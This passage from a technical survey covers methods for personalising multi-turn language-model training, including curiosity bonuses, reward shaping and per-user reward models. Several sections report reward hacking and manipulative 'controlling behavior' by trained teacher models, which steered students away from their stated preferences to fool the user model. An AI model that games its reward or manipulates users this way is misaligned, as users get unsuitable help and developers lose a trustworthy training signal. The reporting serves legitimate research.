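This works only if the mismatch shows in the text, and a polite student may not reveal it. Some students may not know that another kind of lesson would suit them better, and the effects of bad teaching may appear only in an exam a month later. The judge also has to treat the user's wishes as relevant, but the criteria for Education Dialogue did not include fitting the lesson to the student.

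Even where the objection holds, it may lead to a narrower kind of personalisation. A teacher could begin with activities and switch to stories only when a student complains. This avoids having to ask everyone and satisfies the students who speak up, but quiet students who prefer stories keep getting the wrong lesson. When a teacher asks and then fails to adapt, the transcript contains the student's stated preference as evidence of the failure, which may be missing if the teacher never asks.

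Wan and colleagues found signs of this weakness in Education Dialogue. A classifier could identify a student's learning preference from the multi-turn RLHF teacher's lessons mainly because students sometimes stated it without being asked. In one example, a student said they preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on a hands-on lesson. Wan and colleagues report similar behaviour from the multi-turn RLHF teacher and attribute it mainly to the shared reward. Their explanation fits the worked example, though a few dialogues cannot show how often the problem occurs.

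### Why the right reward may not be enough

Wan and colleagues give two reasons why training may miss the best policy even when the reward depends on the user.

The reward arrives only at the end of the conversation, while the most useful question often comes at the beginning. MTPO's critic can pass the result back, but with the discount of 0.95 per turn that Shani and colleagues used, a difference between the actual and predicted reward at the end of a ten-turn lesson counts for only about 63 per cent of its size at the first reply. The critic can give credit earlier if it learns that dialogues tend to go better once the student has stated a preference, but they go better only if the teacher uses that information.

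The other obstacle is that a policy that suits most users already earns a fairly high reward, and small changes to it may lower the reward before they raise it. In the teaching example, a teacher that always offers activities has to learn both to ask and to act on the answer. Let q be the probability that it tells a story after a student asks for one. If it gives activities to everyone else, asking earns 0.7 + 0.3q − 0.1, compared with 0.7 for not asking, so asking increases the reward only if q is above one third. Early in training, when the teacher mostly ignores the answers, asking earns less than not asking, so training discourages the questions that would let it practise using the answers.

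This threshold rises as the minority gets smaller. If only 20 per cent of students like stories, asking increases the teacher's expected reward only if it acts on their answers more than half the time. If only 10 per cent do, asking can at best match the reward for not asking. The teacher might avoid this problem by first learning from students who state a preference unprompted, since it can practise using their remarks without giving up reward to ask a question.

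The reference policy can also keep the model from asking questions. In the sports calendar example, with α at 0.1, an advantage of 0.3 for asking eventually raised its probability from 0.20 to 0.83. If the reference policy asks only 1 per cent of the time, the same advantage raises the probability to only about 0.17. The model then usually answers without asking, even though asking is clearly better and training has fully converged. For the model to ask half the time, the advantage would have to be about 0.46.

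Lowering α to 0.01 removes this limit, and with the same advantage the model would ask almost every time. But it first has to learn about the advantage from its own conversations. If it initially asks in 1 per cent of cases, a batch of 100 lessons contains on average one in which it asks at that point. That lesson may go badly for unrelated reasons, or the teacher may ignore the answer.

Changing the starting model addresses both difficulties. Demonstrations that include clarifying questions could raise the reference probability of asking before reinforcement learning begins. If that probability were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the policy would ask five times as often at the start of training. With α at 0.1 and the same advantage of 0.3, it would end up asking about 51 per cent of the time.

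## What happens when the model is also rewarded for learning about the user?

A developer can also change the reward so that asking questions earns reward from the start. CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective), a method from Wan and colleagues, adds a bonus at each turn for making the user easier to identify, on top of the usual reward at the end of the conversation. The approach comes from *intrinsic motivation*, a line of reinforcement learning research on rewarding agents for exploring or learning as well as for doing their task.

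### How CURIO computes the bonus

Training involves four language models. The policy talks to a simulated user whose type the developers have set in advance, and a reward model scores the finished conversation. The fourth, a *user model*, assigns a probability to each possible user type after each of the user's answers, based on the dialogue so far. Developers can train it for this task or prompt an existing model. They use its probabilities only to calculate the bonus, so the policy still has to work out from the dialogue what the user wants.

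Write b_h(u) for the probability that the user model gives to type u at turn h, and u* for the user's true type. The bonus for a reply is the change between the forecast before the reply and the forecast after the user has answered it. It comes in three main versions:

- accuracy: b_(h+1)(u*) − b_h(u*)
- log-accuracy: ln b_(h+1)(u*) − ln b_h(u*)
- entropy: H(b_h) − H(b_(h+1)), where H(b) = −Σ_u b(u) · ln b(u)

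Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one type has probability one, and highest when all types are equally likely.

Suppose a student can be one of two types, one who likes stories or one who likes activities, and this student likes stories. The user model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type. After the teacher asks a question and the student answers, the probability of the true type rises to 0.9, and it stays there after the next exchange. In a second conversation, the teacher pushes an activity, the student goes along with it, and the probability of the true type falls to 0.1 and stays there.

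| Bonus at each of the two turns | True type goes 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | True type goes 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.40, then 0 | −0.40, then 0 |
| Log-accuracy | +0.59, then 0 | −1.61, then 0 |
| Entropy | +0.37, then 0 | +0.37, then 0 |
| Level of accuracy | 0.90, then 0.90 | 0.10, then 0.10 |

In the first three rows, the whole bonus goes to the exchange that changed the forecast. A single judgement at the end cannot assign credit this precisely. The entropy bonus is the same in both conversations because the user model is equally confident in both, and this bonus does not depend on whether the user model is right.

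The last row shows a *non-differential* reward, which depends on how good the forecast is at each turn, not on how much it has improved. The teacher learns nothing in the second exchange but still earns 0.90 for it. A third exchange would earn about the same, so the policy can raise its total by prolonging the conversation. In the first version of the paper, Wan and colleagues found longer conversations under rewards of this kind.

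Accuracy and log-accuracy differ mostly when the user model assigns a low probability to the user's true type. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.10 gives a reward of 0.09 under accuracy and 2.30 under log-accuracy, and lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 gives penalties of the same size. Log-accuracy therefore heavily penalises a conversation that pushes the probability of the true type close to zero.

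The log-accuracy and entropy bonuses are equal on average if the user model's probabilities are correct. In the teaching example from the previous section, where 70 per cent of students like activities and a question fully reveals a student's type, both average 0.61. The averages differ only when the user model is wrong, and a policy in training can make it wrong by producing dialogues that mislead it.

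The two accuracy bonuses require the user's true type. Developers know this in a simulation because they assigned it, but they usually don't know it for a real user. They can calculate the entropy bonus for any user, but it is also the one that a policy can earn by misleading the user model.

### Exercise Recommendation: the reward already depends on the user

In Exercise Recommendation, the policy plays a health adviser who talks to a simulated user for several turns and then recommends a fitness strategy. Each user has a written profile that determines the right strategy, and the policy earns the final reward only if it recommends that strategy.

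The first version of the paper, from April 2025, did not include a trained agent for this task. The later results are on the project page of Wan and colleagues:

| Training | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 68.5% |
| CURIO, best result | up to 87.5% |

Multi-turn RLHF reduced the share of wrong recommendations from 46 to 31.5 per cent, and the best version of CURIO reduced it to 12.5 per cent. Choosing the best of several versions after seeing the results somewhat overstates CURIO's advantage, but the gap of 19 percentage points is large.

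The baseline's reward also depended on the individual user, so a policy that asked the right questions and acted on the answers would have scored highest with or without the bonus. The gap is therefore evidence that training can fail to find a personalised policy even when one would earn more reward.

The teaching example shows how a bonus can help. Without one, asking and then ignoring the answer earned 0.60, against 0.70 for not asking, which discouraged questions early in training. If a question reveals the student's type, the belief in the true type rises by 0.3 for the 70 per cent of students who like activities and by 0.7 for the other 30 per cent, an average of 0.42. With a weight of 0.25, the accuracy bonus adds about 0.105, so asking and ignoring the answer now earns 0.705, slightly more than not asking, from the start of training. Once the teacher asks routinely, it has many chances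 to learn that following the answer earns another 0.30.

During training, Wan and colleagues saw a *generalisation gap*: the baseline did worse with new users than with the users it had trained on. They hypothesise that it had memorised links between superficial details of the users and the strategies that earned a reward. Suppose two retired teachers in the training set both needed swimming. A policy that had memorised this would recommend swimming to the next retired teacher without asking about injuries. The bonus instead rewards the policy for drawing out answers that help the user model tell types of user apart. The researchers call this "learning how to learn about the user", and the skill carries over to new users.

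This is plausible but remains a hypothesis. CURIO also gives the policy more information during training, because its bonus reflects the user's true type at every turn, whereas the baseline gets a single success or failure signal at the end. Denser feedback might improve results with new users even if the baseline had memorised nothing. The task also suits the method unusually well, because identifying the user's type more or less determines the right recommendation, so learning about the user is nearly the same as doing the task.

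### Education Dialogue: the reward is shared

The simulated lessons of Shani and colleagues are a harder test, because their reward model scores a lesson by one general standard and knowing the student is only part of teaching well. Wan and colleagues kept this shared reward and added the bonuses. Gemini then compared pairs of lessons from different teachers on personalisation (which was better tailored to the student's true preference) and quality (which was more coherent and better overall). The first version of the paper describes the students' learning styles inconsistently, but its examples contrast students who like stories with students who prefer hands-on activities.

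The multi-turn RLHF teacher, trained without a bonus, learned to offer students a "role-playing video", which combines features of several styles and matches none of the students' actual preferences. Wan and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, because the reward model gave the video a spuriously high score. The video resembles the mixed lesson in the earlier teaching example, which can be a sensible compromise when asking has significant drawbacks. But the reward model had no information about the student, so its high score was not evidence that the video suited anyone.

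All the accuracy-based bonuses, including log-accuracy, significantly improved personalisation over this baseline. With the entropy-based rewards, the teachers did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. Separate win rates for each type matter here. A teacher that won 90 per cent of comparisons with students who like activities and 30 per cent with students who like stories would average 60 per cent, which would look like modest progress even though lessons had become worse for half the students.

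Wan and colleagues call the cause "controlling behavior". The lesson described earlier, in which the teacher insisted on a hands-on activity after the student had asked for stories, is one of their examples. The policy earns the entropy bonus when the user model becomes certain, and it can bring that about by steering every lesson towards one style until the student looks like someone who prefers it. The target of this manipulation is the user model, but the student is the one who gets the wrong lesson. (A later section covers manipulation of users in other studies.)

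Most of the bonuses lowered conversation quality, though the differential ones lowered it less than the others. The exception was log-accuracy, whose lessons Gemini rated significantly better than those of the baseline and every other bonus. According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, the method personalises lessons "all while maintaining conversation quality". That holds for a well-chosen bonus, which the researchers identified by comparing the trained teachers. A developer with a new task would have to repeat the comparison.

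The improvement in personalisation is puzzling at first, because a bonus for learning about the student does not obviously reward using that knowledge. In the table, the teachers that ask in the earlier teaching example get the same bonus of 0.105.

| Teacher | User-conditioned reward plus bonus | Shared reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers activities | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Asks, then follows the answer | 1.005 | 0.875 |
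| Asks, then offers activities anyway | 0.705 | 0.905 |

With the user-conditioned reward, the best teacher asks students what they like and adapts its lessons to them. With the shared reward, the bonus for learning about the user leads the best teacher to ask every student what they like, but it still gives them all the same lesson, so the bonus doesn't make it any more helpful.

The trained teachers did better than this, for at least two possible reasons. Unlike the judge in the example, the real reward model reads the student's replies, so it can penalise a lesson that visibly annoys the student. The user model also reads the whole transcript, including the teacher's turns. If a teacher offers a story and the student responds with enthusiasm, the user model assigns an even higher probability to the student liking stories, so adapting can earn part of the bonus. Under an accuracy-based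 bonus, this works only if the teacher has judged the student correctly.

Education Dialogue therefore tests a changed objective as much as easier learning. The accuracy bonus depends on the student's true type, so adding it to a shared reward adds information about the individual that the original reward lacked. This information is indirect, because the bonus measures whether an observer could tell what the student prefers, not whether the student received it.

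### Does the bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

Developers who add a bonus risk creating a new goal by accident. A classic result rules this out for bonuses of a certain form. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward for moving from one state to another leaves the best policy unchanged if the reward is a difference in potential:

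F_h = γ · Φ(x_(h+1)) − Φ(x_h).

The *potential* Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor. Without knowing more about the task, one can't be sure that rewards of any other form will leave the best policy unchanged. This technique is called *potential-based reward shaping*.

With γ set to 1, CURIO's accuracy bonus has this form, with the belief in the true type as its potential. The log-accuracy and entropy bonuses also have this form, with ln b_h(u*) and −H(b_h) as their potentials. Wan and colleagues write that adding these bonuses does not change which policies are optimal, and they hypothesise that it only makes a good policy easier to learn. They acknowledge that the non-differential rewards do not have this guarantee.

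The claim needs a qualification, because conversations end. Over N turns, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

total bonus = Φ(x_N) − Φ(x_0).

The policy influences how the conversation ends, so it affects the final potential but not the initial one. In the example, the final potential minus the initial potential is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The policy is therefore maximising the original reward plus the user model's final accuracy, which is a different objective. Discounting shrinks the final term towards zero in a task that never ends, but a ten-turn conversation is too short for that.

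Researchers who study reward shaping have known about this problem for some time. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) traces the observation to Eck and colleagues, who also extended shaping to problems with a hidden state, the setting CURIO uses. The standard fix is to set the potential to zero at the last step, as Grzes recommends in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The table compares the two ways of calculating the accuracy bonus for two-turn conversations.

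| Belief in the true type | Bonuses without the repair | Total | Bonuses with a final potential of zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | +0.4, 0 | 0.4 | +0.4, −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0, +0.4 | 0.4 | 0, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the repair, the bonus adds up to the same total in every conversation, so it cannot make one policy better than another. Without the repair, the two conversations that identify the user each earn 0.4 more than the one that does not. These two earn the same amount even though, in the second, the teacher learns the student's preference only from the last answer, too late to use it in a reply.

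CURIO, as Wan and colleagues describe it, rewards the model after each turn for improving its knowledge of the user, and doesn't deduct that reward at the end. The extra reward can change which approach scores highest. In a variant of the teaching example, the lesson is short, so asking lowers the score by 0.25. Giving everybody a mixed lesson then scores 0.80, while asking and adapting scores 0.75. A bonus of 0.105 raises the score for asking and adapting to 0.855, so the model questions students who would have been better off without the questions.

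*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the general condition that, from any point in the episode, the expected difference between the discounted final potential and the current potential must not depend on what the agent does next. The paper also describes two conversion methods that meet this condition by subtracting all the agent's accumulated bonuses at the last step.

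A bonus can help an algorithm with a critic even if the developer later takes all of it back, because the gain of 0.4 arrives right after the question and the deduction comes much later. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a result by Wiewiora that this kind of shaping is equivalent to a careful choice of starting values. For a teacher, this means starting with a critic that already predicts lessons will go better once the student's preference is known. An algorithm that adds up each conversation's rewards and compares the totals, like the basic form of GRPO, would gain nothing, because all the totals shift by the same amount.

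The full guarantee, that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, would be useful in Exercise Recommendation, where the best policy is already personalised and the only difficulty is finding it. In Education Dialogue, if the shared reward favours a generic lesson, the guarantee would mean that a generic lesson remains the best policy. The gains there must therefore come from the leftover final term, from training that stopped short of the optimum, or from a shared reward that already favoured some adaptation. The experiments do not separate these explanations. The controlling behaviour is a further sign that the theorem describes the trained models poorly, because the reduction in entropy is also a difference in potential.

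### Rewarding questions by the answer they make possible

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had already rewarded a model for asking useful questions, and their reward depends on the task as well as on the person. They used three models:

1. The Questioner, Mistral 7B, receives a request such as how to prepare for a job interview and can ask questions over up to three turns.
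2. The Roleplayer, Mixtral 8x7B, answers as a person with a written profile that the Questioner cannot see.
3. The Oracle, GPT-4, sees the profile and the request but no conversation, and writes a personalised "gold" answer.

A conversation's score is the log probability that the original Mistral model assigns to the gold answer, given the request and the conversation. The score rises when a question brings out information that raises this probability.

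For each pair of request and profile, Andukuri and colleagues generated ten conversations, kept the one with the highest score, and fine-tuned the original model on the questions in that conversation. They masked the Roleplayer's answers, for the same reason that multi-turn DPO masks the user's words. Then they repeated the process with the improved model. They did not use a critic or a reinforcement learning update. The data covered 550 requests and 110 profiles, and they set aside 50 requests and ten profiles for testing.

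After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answer to the original model's on 72 per cent of the test tasks. Each win rate is based on about 300 comparisons, so sampling error is around five points either way. With other models as the Roleplayer, the best win rates were 65 and 62 per cent, so part of the skill was specific to the simulated user the model had trained with.

When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on the questions, it lost its ability to answer and its win rate fell from round to round. They prevented this by also training on final replies written by the previous version of the model. When they trained on the Oracle's gold answers instead, the model learned to mention facts about the person that had not come up in the conversation, and its win rate first fell and then settled at 50 per cent. They also tested having the trained model ask the questions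 and the original model write the final answer. This combination won only 57 per cent of the time after two rounds of training and 50 per cent after three. Much of the 72 per cent win rate therefore came from learning to use the answers.

To check whether the questions brought out personal information at all, the researchers ran a control experiment in which the Roleplayer answered with a different person's profile. The gold answers still became more probable over the rounds, partly because people's interests overlap, but they remained much less probable than with the right profile.

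CURIO rewards a question that identifies the user's type whether or not the type matters for the request. STaR-GATE rewards learning the name of a user's cat only if the name helps to predict the gold answer. This is closer to the value of information, and to Shah's household robot, which asks only questions whose answers might change its plans. But the score also depends on the Oracle's writing habits. One published gold answer greets an astrophysicist called Zara by name before advising her on an interview, so asking her name would have raised the score without improving the advice. The method also needs a full profile for every training user. In an exploratory run without GPT-4, Llama 3 8B played all three roles and reached a 65 per cent win rate after one round, against 66 per cent with GPT-4 as the Oracle, so at least the Oracle need not be a stronger model than the one being trained.

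### Beliefs about the user in later work

A user's type is fixed in CURIO, but moods and intentions change as people talk. *Dream to Chat* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamCUB, a framework that trains the policy and critic together with a *world model* for dialogue, which predicts what the user will write next and the user's emotion, sentiment and intention. The paper reports state-of-the-art results in classifying emotions and identifying sentiment, better dialogue, and good transfer to empathetic conversations. These results bear only loosely on learning a stable preference, because a model can recognise that someone is frustrated without knowing how they like to be taught.

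*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) applies curiosity when the system chooses each reply, rather than through the training reward. The system keeps a belief about the user's current state, corrects its predictions when the user answers unexpectedly, and compares possible actions by simulating how the conversation would continue. One term in the comparison favours actions that should reduce the system's uncertainty about the user. This term matters less as the system gets to know someone, because there is less uncertainty to remove.

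Other developers limit the bonus by hand. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) starts with a personalised reward and adds a small bonus for reducing uncertainty about which of several archetypes a user belongs to. Each archetype combines a level of health literacy with a level of confidence in one's own abilities. The bonus has a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and in the simulator it applies only to the first two turns. This limit discourages endless questioning, but it does not restore the guarantee from shaping theory, because the bonuses still add up to the uncertainty removed in those two turns and nothing later subtracts that amount.

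*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) departs further from the theory. Its bonus is the rise in belief in the correct answer at each turn, with any fall counted as zero, so that the agent can follow a promising line of questions without being penalised for temporary doubt. Ignoring falls breaks the cancellation that makes potentials harmless. If the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again, the ordinary differences add up to 0.4 but the clipped ones add up to 0.8, so the agent earns twice the bonus by wavering. A separate efficiency term in the reward may limit this. The method calculates advantages turn by turn, and it beat the supervised starting model at every model size tested.

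The reward in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) comes closest to combining CURIO's precise credit with STaR-GATE's focus on the answer. A question receives an immediate reward for each new piece of relevant information it elicits, up to a cap that stops one sprawling question from dominating training. It also receives a lookahead value, which reflects how well the conversation can go from that point on. A question that elicits nothing new receives the average lookahead value at that stage minus a penalty for the wasted turn. The underlying goal is how well the final answer covers what the user needed, minus a penalty for length.

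An accurate picture of a user does not always lead to better help, as *MaxIM* (2026) shows most clearly. It trains models to keep a running summary of what a user wants, and its tests started from 500 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. On a ten-point scale for the accuracy of the final belief about the user, *MaxIM* scored 9.00 and two other trained methods scored 8.98 and 8.79. Yet GPT-4.1 rated a live assistant lower when it used summaries from either of the other two methods than when it had no summary. A summary should have been most useful in the 158 longest conversations, where the assistant could no longer see the user's early requirements, but only the policies with an information-based bonus did better there than having no summary.

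## How can the reward itself be made specific to a user?

A bonus for learning about the user leaves the main reward unchanged. A user-conditioned reward instead scores each reply by the standards of the person who receives it. Outside a simulation, the user type u is unknown, so the reward model needs some other description of the user. This can be a list of numbers learned from the person's choices, a set of personal weights on qualities that the model scores for everyone, or a summary in words. Most of the designs below score single replies, so they determine whose preferences count but not how to credit an early question for its later effects.

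### A vector for each user

P-RLHF is the system by Li and colleagues that learns unstated preferences from each user's earlier choices. It stores them as a vector, a list of numbers, which is the sum of a part that all users share and a personal offset:

e_u = e_0 + o_u.

The language model reads the vector before the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. Training adjusts the vectors and the model together. The loss is a personalised form of DPO:

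loss = α · (DPO loss with the user's vector e_u) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with e_0 alone).

The second term uses the same comparisons without the users' identities, so e_0 comes to represent what users have in common. For a known user, the method needs a record of past choices before the first message. A new user gets e_0, plus whatever a written self-description adds. The vector does not change during the conversation.

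Li and colleagues first tested the method on an invented preference. They relabelled data from ten annotators of Reddit summaries so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. Ordinary DPO learned to write long summaries for everybody. The personalised model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success, since no text is shorter. If a user always picks the shorter text, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when the difference in scores is infinite, and the shortest possible text scores highest. But no real reader wants an empty summary, so a reward can match all of a person's recorded choices and still be wrong about what they want.

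The next test used P-SOUPS, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose between replies according to six preference profiles, such as wanting concise answers or wanting expert-level ones. GPT-4 preferred the P-RLHF model's replies to those of ordinary DPO 91 per cent of the time. The starting model, Tulu-7B, was a stronger competitor when its prompt included the user's preference. The P-RLHF model beat it 70 per cent of the time without being given that description, though only 48 per cent for one profile. Tulu-7B is old and small, and a current model would probably make better use of a written preference.

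PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, is closer to everyday use. In this test, standard DPO was also given the participants' descriptions of themselves. GPT-4o, playing the participant, preferred P-RLHF in 62 to 66 per cent of 76 cases from 20 people. This is weak evidence, because the sampling error is about 11 points either way and ties counted as wins for both sides. In a larger sample of 256 turns from 70 people, P-RLHF won 65 per cent using the vectors but not the written descriptions.

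### Working out the vector from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, removed the need to train a vector for each person. Their method, VPL, has an *encoder*, a network that reads several of a user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over vectors, written z. The reward model then scores replies as r(y | z). Training maximises

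average over z of [log-probability of a further choice by the same user, given z] − KL(encoder's distribution of z ‖ standard distribution).

The first term makes z useful for predicting what the user will choose. The KL term keeps z close to a fixed bell-shaped distribution, which limits how much detail the encoder can store about any one user. A new user answers two to eight comparisons from a fixed list, and the encoder computes z from those answers without further training.

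Bradley–Terry scores can spread much more widely for one user than for another, so a policy trained on them directly would learn mostly from the users with the widest spread. Before training, Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the user prefers that reply to others in the data. This is the Borda count again, but calculated separately for each user, so the majority's preferences cannot override anyone else's.

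For language models, Poddar and colleagues tested how well VPL predicts users' choices, but not how well a policy trained on it writes. In one test, one simulated user always chose the more helpful reply and another always chose the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs of replies on which the two users agreed. With Llama 2, an ordinary reward model predicted 47 per cent of choices correctly and VPL predicted 76 per cent. With four simulated users and the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 53 and 61 per cent. VPL still beat the ordinary model when a quarter of a user's answers were wrong, but not when half were.

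Because the encoder gives a distribution over z, VPL can also choose the comparisons that should reveal most about z. In simulated robot and navigation tasks, this halved the number of questions needed for the same performance. However, the questions come in a survey before the conversation. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that VPL cannot yet use preferences that come up naturally in conversation.

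Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can also collapse into a shared reward. When each user has made few choices and the reward model is very flexible, the model may learn to ignore z. Their method creates an imaginary opposite of each user, with every choice reversed, and uses the contrast between the two to guide the encoder. They report less collapse and better predictions.

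### Shared qualities, personal weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people differ mainly in how much they value a small number of qualities. Their method, PReF, scores a reply as a weighted sum:

r_u(y) = λ_1 · φ_1(y) + λ_2 · φ_2(y) + … + λ_J · φ_J(y).

The *base rewards* φ are the same for everyone, and only the weights λ differ between users. Adding a new user therefore requires estimating only J weights, about six in the experiments, instead of a whole reward model.

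Suppose there are two base rewards, one for detail and one for friendliness, and four replies to a question about taking up running.

| Reply | Detail | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A: detailed and formal | +1 | −1 |
| B: brief and friendly | −1 | +1 |
| C: detailed and friendly | +1 | +1 |
| D: brief and formal | −1 | −1 |

Dana and Eli are new users, so both start with weights of zero. PReF shows them A and B. Dana picks A, which may mean that she likes detail or that she dislikes friendliness. PReF fits her weights by maximising the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of her choice minus a penalty on large weights, here half the sum of their squares. This gives her weights of 0.37 for detail and −0.37 for friendliness. Eli picks B, and his weights are the reverse.

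For the next comparison, PReF chooses the pair whose predicted outcome could change most, given what is still uncertain about the weights. Another pair like A and B would score 1.9 on this measure for either user, while C and D score 2.8, because the first answer gave no information about whether the two weights are both high or both low. So PReF shows C and D, and both users pick C.

| User | Choices | Weight on detail | Weight on friendliness |
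|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A, then C | 0.74 | 0 |
| Eli | B, then C | 0 | 0.74 |

Once Dana and Eli have given two answers each, PReF predicts that Dana would prefer A to B about 81 per cent of the time and Eli 19 per cent. A shared reward fitted to the same answers would score A and B equally. It would rank C first, and C suits both users, so a generic reply does no harm here. Personal weights help only when no single reply can satisfy everyone, for instance if Eli wanted brevity and not friendliness.

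Learning the base rewards is harder than fitting the weights, because the weights are also unknown at first. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. They get a first estimate using singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting a table into a few underlying factors, and refine it with further training. This approach requires many users to have judged the same pairs. Few public datasets meet that requirement, so the researchers relied largely on users simulated by language models.

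In one such dataset, 84 simulated users each had two traits, such as a taste for short answers. The table gives the scores after a new user answered 5, 10 or 20 comparisons. PAL is an older method that represents a user as a point and scores replies higher the closer they are to that point.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| VPL | 78 | 80 | 80 |
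| PAL | 56 | 59 | 61 |

Shenfeld and colleagues describe these percentages as a measure of predicting choices in one place and as win rates in another. VPL did equally well with five answers but hardly improved with more. PReF learned as much from 15 comparisons chosen by uncertainty as from more than 40 chosen at random. On a version of PRISM with simulated labels, replies fitted to ten answers beat unpersonalised ones 80 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for replies that followed participants' own written instructions.

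The researchers also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of replies. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's usual answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57 to 77. This is one of the few results here with real people, and the adaptation used no data from them beyond their first 15 choices. But the test didn't compare these answers with ones adapted to a different volunteer, so part of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

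PReF does not change the language model. It can generate several replies and deliver the one with the highest personal score, so adding a user takes little extra work. Later work has begun to combine PReF with VPL's approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses one set of a user's choices to infer their preferences, then computes the personal reward for other replies.

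### How the methods compare when users disagree

Each of these projects chose its own data, which makes their results hard to compare. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, ran eight methods on the same three datasets, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The datasets differ in how much users disagree:

- In P-SOUPS, with six simulated users, at least one user dissents on every pair, and on 98 per cent of pairs at least 30 per cent of users do.
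- In Personal-LLM, eight ready-made reward models play the users. Someone dissents on 87 per cent of pairs, but 30 per cent or more do so on only 16 per cent.
- In TL;DR, five human annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. They disagreed on about half of the pairs.

The table shows the share of choices that a reward model predicted correctly after training on the largest amount of data. GPO (Group Preference Optimization) adds a network that learns to predict a person's choices from their earlier ones.

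| Reward model | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all users | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Shared, with the user's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| P-RLHF's user vector | 86% | 88% | 68% |

On P-SOUPS, a shared reward cannot do much better than guessing because the users want opposite things, and a reward with a user vector beats it by 37 points. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human choices, the lead is four points. Personalisation had less to gain there because the annotators mostly agreed with each other and nobody is perfectly consistent. Simulated users with opposite, unchanging tastes therefore make personalisation look more valuable than it may be for many real tasks.

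The user vector also needs plenty of data. With 1,000 training examples from P-SOUPS, it predicted 55 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 74 per cent for separate models. With 10,000 examples, it predicted 83 per cent correctly, compared with 79 per cent for separate models. Putting a user's three most relevant earlier choices into the language model's prompt did no better than chance on any dataset, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the model's small size.

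Average accuracy hides how well a method works for people with unusual tastes. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only a third of the time. The shared model predicted 35 per cent of this user's choices, the user vector 57 per cent and a separate model 71 per cent. The user vector predicted at least 83 per cent for each of the other seven users, so learning from everyone together still works less well for the outlier. VPL's results were identical to the shared model's for all eight users. The collapse that Kim and Kim later described would produce this match, although Dong and colleagues did not test for it.

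A separate test, again on Personal-LLM, used new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. It left out P-RLHF because that method has no way to fit a vector to a new user. A shared reward model predicted 74 per cent of a new user's choices. Using the model of the most similar known user gave 73 to 75 per cent, and training the shared model a little further on the new user's data gave 71 to 73 per cent. GPO reached 83 per cent with 30 comparisons and 85 per cent with 100, as good as a separate model trained on a full set of data. But GPO had learned almost nothing from P-SOUPS, so its success may not extend to users who disagree strongly. Thirty comparisons is also a lot to ask of someone before their first conversation.

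Dong and colleagues use the term *personalisation tax* for what a model loses in other respects when it is personalised. They took a reward model already trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned replies, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of paired replies in which one is known to be better.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
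| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Separate for each user, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Shared by all users, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate for each user, Personal-LLM | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Shared by all users, Personal-LLM | 83% | 75% | 91% |

Personalised training on P-SOUPS lowered safety scores by ten points, while training on TL;DR did not lower them. According to the abstract, personalisation can introduce "up to 20% safety misalignment", but the table shows that a shared reward model trained on the same data lost 22 points. The damage therefore seems to come from further training on narrow or contradictory data. Separate models lost less, perhaps because each user's choices are at least consistent. These tests measure how reward models rank replies, not how safe the replies of a policy trained on such a reward would be.

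### Summaries and complaints from real conversations

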